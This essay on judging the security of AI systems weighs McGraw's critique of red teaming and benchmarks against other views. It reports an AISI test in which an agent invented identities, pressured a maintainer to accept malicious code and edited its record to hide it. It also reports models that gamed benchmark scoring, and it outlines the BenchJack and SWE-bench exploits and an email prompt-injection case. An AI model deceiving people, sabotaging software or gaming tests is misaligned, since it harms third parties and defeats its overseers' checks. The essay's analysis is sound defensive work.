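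It's only an anecdote, but in it a sentence anyone could have typed misled capable systems. Better reasoning should help a model notice that an instruction in a cleaning contract is suspicious, but it won't reliably reveal who wrote the instruction or whether that person had the authority to give it. A more capable model can also do more damage when an attacker misleads it. The case for separating instructions from data, restricting access and checking outputs is at least as strong as it was in 2024.

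Some of McGraw's other advice has held up less well. He agreed with Farrow that LLMs are wrong for medicine because medicine isn't word prediction, but a hospital can no longer rule them out on that basis. It has to measure how well the system performs the task, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and whether staff catch them.

The advice to keep uses tightly bounded still holds, but following it means giving up more useful work as models improve. Schulz said organisations grant agents so much autonomy because that is where they see the most help. McGraw doesn't offer a way to decide how much autonomy is worth the risk, and if a CISO simply says no, the sales department may go ahead anyway.

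Some models can write out their reasoning, and Vigna expects people to use this "chain of thought" to explain what a system did. McGraw objected that the written reasoning might be false. A company that doesn't trust a model shouldn't trust its explanation either, so it can use the explanation as a clue in an investigation but shouldn't authorise an action based on it.

### Easier targets

Another objection is that focusing on the model is misplaced because attackers have simpler ways in. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, whose company Protect AI sold security for AI systems, told Dark Reading in January 2024 that an attacker trying to trick a model or steal from it would do better to find the target company's AI engineers on LinkedIn and deceive them by posing as someone else. His remark is somewhat more credible because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

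He was probably right about attacks that require tampering with a model or copying it. But when an assistant is connected to email, an attacker no longer has to study the model or fool an engineer, because anyone who knows an employee's address can put text into a prompt. EchoLeak took an email and an ordinary question to Copilot, without the moment of inattention needed to deceive an employee.

Vendors do exaggerate the danger. When McGraw raised research on "zero-click" data theft from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, Gadi Evron complained that marketing departments now apply the term to attacks that require a lot of action by the victim. A CISO can identify the serious cases by asking who can supply text that each assistant reads. If only employees can, and the documents are all internal, the company should probably spend money on preventing password theft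 and phishing first. Before deploying an assistant that opens email from strangers, the company should reduce what the assistant can access.

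## How to judge whether an AI system is secure

A company that has restricted its assistant still needs to know whether it is secure. As evidence, vendors and consultants tend to offer either a red-team report, which describes what happened when friendly attackers tried to make the system misbehave, or a benchmark score, which measures how a model did on a fixed set of tasks. McGraw thinks either one can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure.

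McGraw starts from the claim that security is a property of a whole system. A model that resists manipulation can still be part of an application that emails contracts to strangers, so testing the model alone misses much of what could go wrong. Testing the whole application is better, but passing shows only that the system survives the attacks in the test, and a real attacker may use a different one.

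Repeated testing gives only limited evidence that a model is secure. If a model resists an attack in 100 independent attempts, an engineer can be fairly confident that the attack works less than about 3% of the time. That would be reassuring if the failures were accidental, but an attacker can keep trying, and an attack that works 3% of the time has an even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts. The estimate also covers only the attack that the engineer thought to test.

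### The badness-o-meter

McGraw made this argument about ordinary software in *Application Security Testing Tools*, a magazine column from November 2004. He called products that run ready-made attacks against a program "badness-o-meters". Their readings range from "deep trouble" to "who knows?", because a program that fails their handful of tests has serious problems, but one that passes may still be insecure.

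McGraw's 2006 Dr. Dobb's article, *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, explains why penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission, had worked well for networks. Networks consist of familiar parts, and engineers know which connections a firewall should block and which programs need updating, so a tester can check for known mistakes. A company's own software is unlike anyone else's, so nobody has a list of mistakes to check for. LLM applications are an extreme case because they accept any text. The article also warns that finding a problem deep inside a program may not tell anyone how to fix it. Finding a prompt that fools a model may not either, because no line of code contains the mistake.

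McGraw wanted companies to keep testing. He hoped that everyone would buy a badness-o-meter and that the readings would shock them into building security in from the start. In the mailing list post *ddj*, McGraw (2006) ranked penetration testing third among his software security practices but called it a bad way to start. In *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?*, McGraw (2005) advised testers to work from a risk analysis of the system's design and aim at its weakest parts.

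The 2004 column also recommends canned tests as a low bar for off-the-shelf products. Customers can reject products that fail. Most companies that use LLMs use off-the-shelf models, so they can run the same simple attacks against several vendors' models and drop the ones that do badly.

### Red teaming

By March 2024 McGraw was putting it more rudely. He told Farrow in an interview that red teaming models to see if they are safe was "a crock of shit", and asked him to print it. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he said.

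McGraw was annoyed that the White House supported a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2023. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, that event consisted of prompt-hacking challenges that almost anyone could try. The 2024 event concentrated on how to report flaws in a single model, which seems more useful because someone has to act on the flaws.

McGraw also accused NIST of believing that evaluators can try known attacks on a new system, find nothing and declare it secure. This seems unfair, because NIST (2025) describes its catalogue of attacks as a common language for future standards and guides, not as a test that a system can pass. His criticism would better fit *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, in which CAISI, NIST's AI centre, calls such competitions a unique way to assess how secure today's systems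 are.

Apostol Vassilev, who supervises research on AI security at NIST, accepts most of McGraw's premise, since he too thinks that some malicious prompts will always get through. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) reports his conclusion that companies must keep red teaming and updating their guardrails, and must be able to limit the damage from successful attacks. He wants an equilibrium in which new exploits are difficult and costly to find.

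That somewhat resembles "penetrate and patch", the habit McGraw has spent his career attacking. But Vassilev's programme doesn't require anyone to declare the system secure, and it includes a plan for failure. It also suggests a useful measure, how long skilled attackers need to find a new way in, though the figure would go out of date quickly. Rob van der Veer, who founded an AI security project at the security community OWASP, told Goldman that new models find weaknesses in AI systems faster and at scale.

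The academic study *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) is fairer than McGraw's outburst. It treats red teaming as a valuable idea but argues that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

### What the UK institute's test found

A test in July 2026 shows how much running a model can reveal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. It left internet access on and switched off the vendors' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

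In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody could have predicted all that from a diagram of the system, so the incident is evidence that red teaming has some value. It also supports McGraw's point about clean reports. The exercise was designed to measure hacking skill, and its scores alone would not have revealed the misconduct. AISI noticed because its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, so an evaluator who stopped after ten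 would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The numbers don't show how often ordinary products would behave this way. AISI had configured some tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed it couldn't solve them within the rules, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI also couldn't be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and a model that thinks the people it deceives are part of a test may behave differently in real use.

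### Benchmarks and the Berkeley study

McGraw's institute, BIML, extended the argument to benchmarks in its May 2026 report *No Security Meter for AI*, the source of McGraw's November talk. In the newsletter announcing the report, BIML calls AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken". Publishing a benchmark contaminates it, since the questions can end up in later models' training data. Benchmarks also tend to measure narrow performance instead of general ability, and security is harder to measure than ability because it emerges from the whole system. BIML compares AI security today, when people talk about prompt injection and red teaming, with software security in 1998, when they talked mostly about one kind of memory error and penetration testing. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the report on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*).

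As evidence, the newsletter cites a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which researchers reportedly got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a task. The individual results in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) show near-perfect scores on seven of the eight. The exploits scored 100% or almost exactly that on six benchmarks, about 98% on one called GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer.

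The Berkeley team then built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to do this automatically (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). BenchJack reads a benchmark's code and maps where the scoring software handles material that the tested agent controls. It checks those places for eight kinds of flaw, then writes and runs an exploit, which may use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. Across ten benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

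One of them was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent gets 500 real bug reports and has to repair the programs. The benchmark runs its tests in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) that holds the agent's repair. An agent can therefore change every result to a pass, without fixing any bugs, by adding a nine-line file that the testing program loads automatically.

The researchers set out to cheat, so their results don't show that vendors' published scores come from cheating. Most models presumably get most of their marks legitimately, but some cheat without a researcher's help. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, although the model had found about a quarter of its correct answers by looking them up in the project's history. They also cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that two 2025-era models exploited the scoring in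 more than 30% of runs.

A bigger gap in BIML's use of the study is that none of the ten benchmarks was meant to measure a model's security. They measure skills such as programming and web browsing, so BIML is arguing by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because it should be easier to check whether an agent fixed a bug than whether a system is secure, and the people who built these benchmarks had trouble checking bug fixes.

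For a CISO, the most useful part of the study may be the researchers' attempt to repair the benchmarks. Their patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of them. Those four benchmarks already had sounder designs, with features such as strong separation between the agent and the scoring software. Three more rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% in all four, and to zero in two. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the scoring software together needed a redesign. McGraw has been saying something close to this about software since the 1990s.

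(The zero is itself a reading on a badness-o-meter. It means that BenchJack found no way in.)

### A model that is good at security

McGraw told Goldman that current benchmarks mostly measure how well AI systems perform security tasks, not how secure the systems are. Buyers can easily confuse the two because both are described with the word "security".

An example is the Deception Benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which uses 14,822 code samples to test whether a model can distinguish real vulnerabilities from code that only looks risky. The result matters to a company choosing a model to review its code, since false alarms waste engineers' time. But a model could get the highest score and still obey an instruction hidden in the code it was reviewing. Mythos 5 is a more worrying case, because the skills that make a model good at finding weaknesses also make its misconduct more dangerous.

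These skill benchmarks are also becoming less useful. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that one red-teaming company's agents beat every public benchmark of hacking ability within four weeks. The company wants new tests that measure how much effort a longer attack takes in a realistic network.

Some benchmarks do test the model's own resistance to attack. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, presents one that compares a system's safety performance under normal conditions with its performance under attack, using the same criteria both times. MLCommons describes this as a way to quantify AI security. It is a sensible way to compare how well two models resist the attacks in the test, but it doesn't show whether a company's email assistant has access to too many files.

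### Assurance and Venables's five classes of control

McGraw does not expect anyone to produce a security meter for AI. He recommends instead that companies clean up their WHAT piles, the training data that take the place of instructions, and manage risk through good assurance processes. Assurance means evidence from how people designed, built and checked a system. His earlier work adds architectural risk analysis, which testers use to decide where to look.

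Evidence that the contract assistant in the previous section is secure might start with the architect's map of where data enters and leaves. Testers would then attack those routes. An engineer could also read the ordinary code that restricts who receives the email and work out how it handles every possible address. If the model had only learned not to email strangers, no number of trial prompts would give the same confidence.

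On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, Phil Venables, the former Google Cloud CISO, offered a way to organise such evidence. He said that people discussing AI security fixate on individual attacks, of which there will be thousands, and that companies should think in terms of classes of control that each work against many attacks. He named five classes, and the last column of the table adds evidence that a CISO could ask for under each.

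| Class of control | What it covers | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Software lifecycle | The integrity of the software and its supply chain | A list of components and versions, with a record of who reviewed each change |
| Data governance | Training, fine-tuning and test data, and the model's parameters | The source of each dataset and the names of people who can edit it |
| Operational risk | Guardrails, circuit breakers and other predictable checks on an unpredictable model | A demonstration that the circuit breaker stops the application |
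| Identity and access | What each application and agent may do | Each agent's permissions and the person who approved them |
| Testing and validation | Continuous testing, because an AI system's behaviour can drift | Results over time, including failures and what the company changed afterwards |

Venables included testing, and nothing in McGraw's argument rules it out. A company that has only the last row filled in has a badness-o-meter.

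### BSIMM and an AI version

McGraw's model for measuring assurance is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which he helped create in 2009. He and two colleagues interviewed the heads of software security at nine companies and listed the activities those companies carried out. An assessor can now go through the list with another company and compare its programme with everyone else's. McGraw told Venables, who had helped with the project, that they took care to describe what the best teams were doing instead of telling them what to do. Synopsys' *BSIMM15* (2025) covers 121 organisations in eight industries.

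On the podcast, McGraw asked whether enough companies do machine learning security in a stable way to build an AI version. Venables thought the field was "on the cusp" and suggested that BIML could host the project. Venables also pointed to several existing sets of controls, including Google's Secure AI Framework and AIUC-1, a standard that auditors can use. But these mostly specify what companies should do, and McGraw replied that he was asking about groups inside individual companies.

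Venables says that few companies outside banking are well organised, which suggests that a full AI version would be premature. Describing common practice too early is also risky. If BIML is right that most security people are still preoccupied with prompt injection and red teaming, a survey of what they do in 2026 would record a lot of red teaming. A company could then score well by using several badness-o-meters, which are tests that can show a system is insecure but can't show it is secure.

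A harder question for McGraw is whether process measures reduce breaches. The BSIMM counts activities, so a high score is not evidence that a company has fewer breaches. Comparing companies wouldn't settle the question, because those with large security programmes are often bigger targets and notice more of their breaches, while richer companies can afford better staff and equipment as well as more process.

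There is better evidence that changing a design can remove a class of flaw. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its engineers began writing new code in languages that prevent such errors. These are Google's own figures, and they count vulnerabilities, not breaches. The Berkeley repairs also support this. As for process, a human reviewer stopped the malicious code in AISI's incident, but AISI itself warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This evidence makes McGraw's recommendation plausible, but a CISO can't use it to predict how many breaches a given assurance programme will prevent.

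### Who owns the risk

Somebody has to collect the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. Venables, who spent 17 years as CISO of Goldman Sachs, said on the podcast that banks are ahead because they were already using algorithms and machine learning. They have teams that validate models, as well as lawyers and compliance staff who understand the subject. Even at banks, AI security is spread across several teams.

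Elsewhere the job tends to go to the CISO. Venables described board meetings in which a CISO presents plans for using AI in security and for securing AI, and the directors then ask about safety, bias, compliance and privacy. Some CISOs welcome the bigger job, which he called "chief digital risk officer", and others resist it. He thought they might need to embrace it.

That is probably good advice for a CISO whose authority matches the responsibility. A security department can check an agent's permissions, but it may not know whether a hiring model treats applicants fairly. If the board wants one person to answer for everything, that person needs the power to call on the lawyers and data scientists and to stop a launch.

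### Companies that can't wait

When McGraw described AI evaluations and red-team reports as fancy badness-o-meters on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, Gadi Evron objected that companies can't wait for something better. He said he didn't know if there would ever be a real security meter, but employees are adopting AI without waiting for the security department, and a CISO can't wait for next year's budget either. Evron thought a badness-o-meter might help, and that a little fear might too, though he had spent his career trying to avoid scaring people. He sells AI security, so he benefits if companies act quickly.

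McGraw seems to have agreed that a badness-o-meter is useful at the moment because it would find plenty of problems. He wrote the same in 2006. A company in a hurry can run a cheap test this week if it first decides which failures would stop the launch. It needs to decide first because once the sales department has announced a date, someone will find a reason to dismiss each failure.
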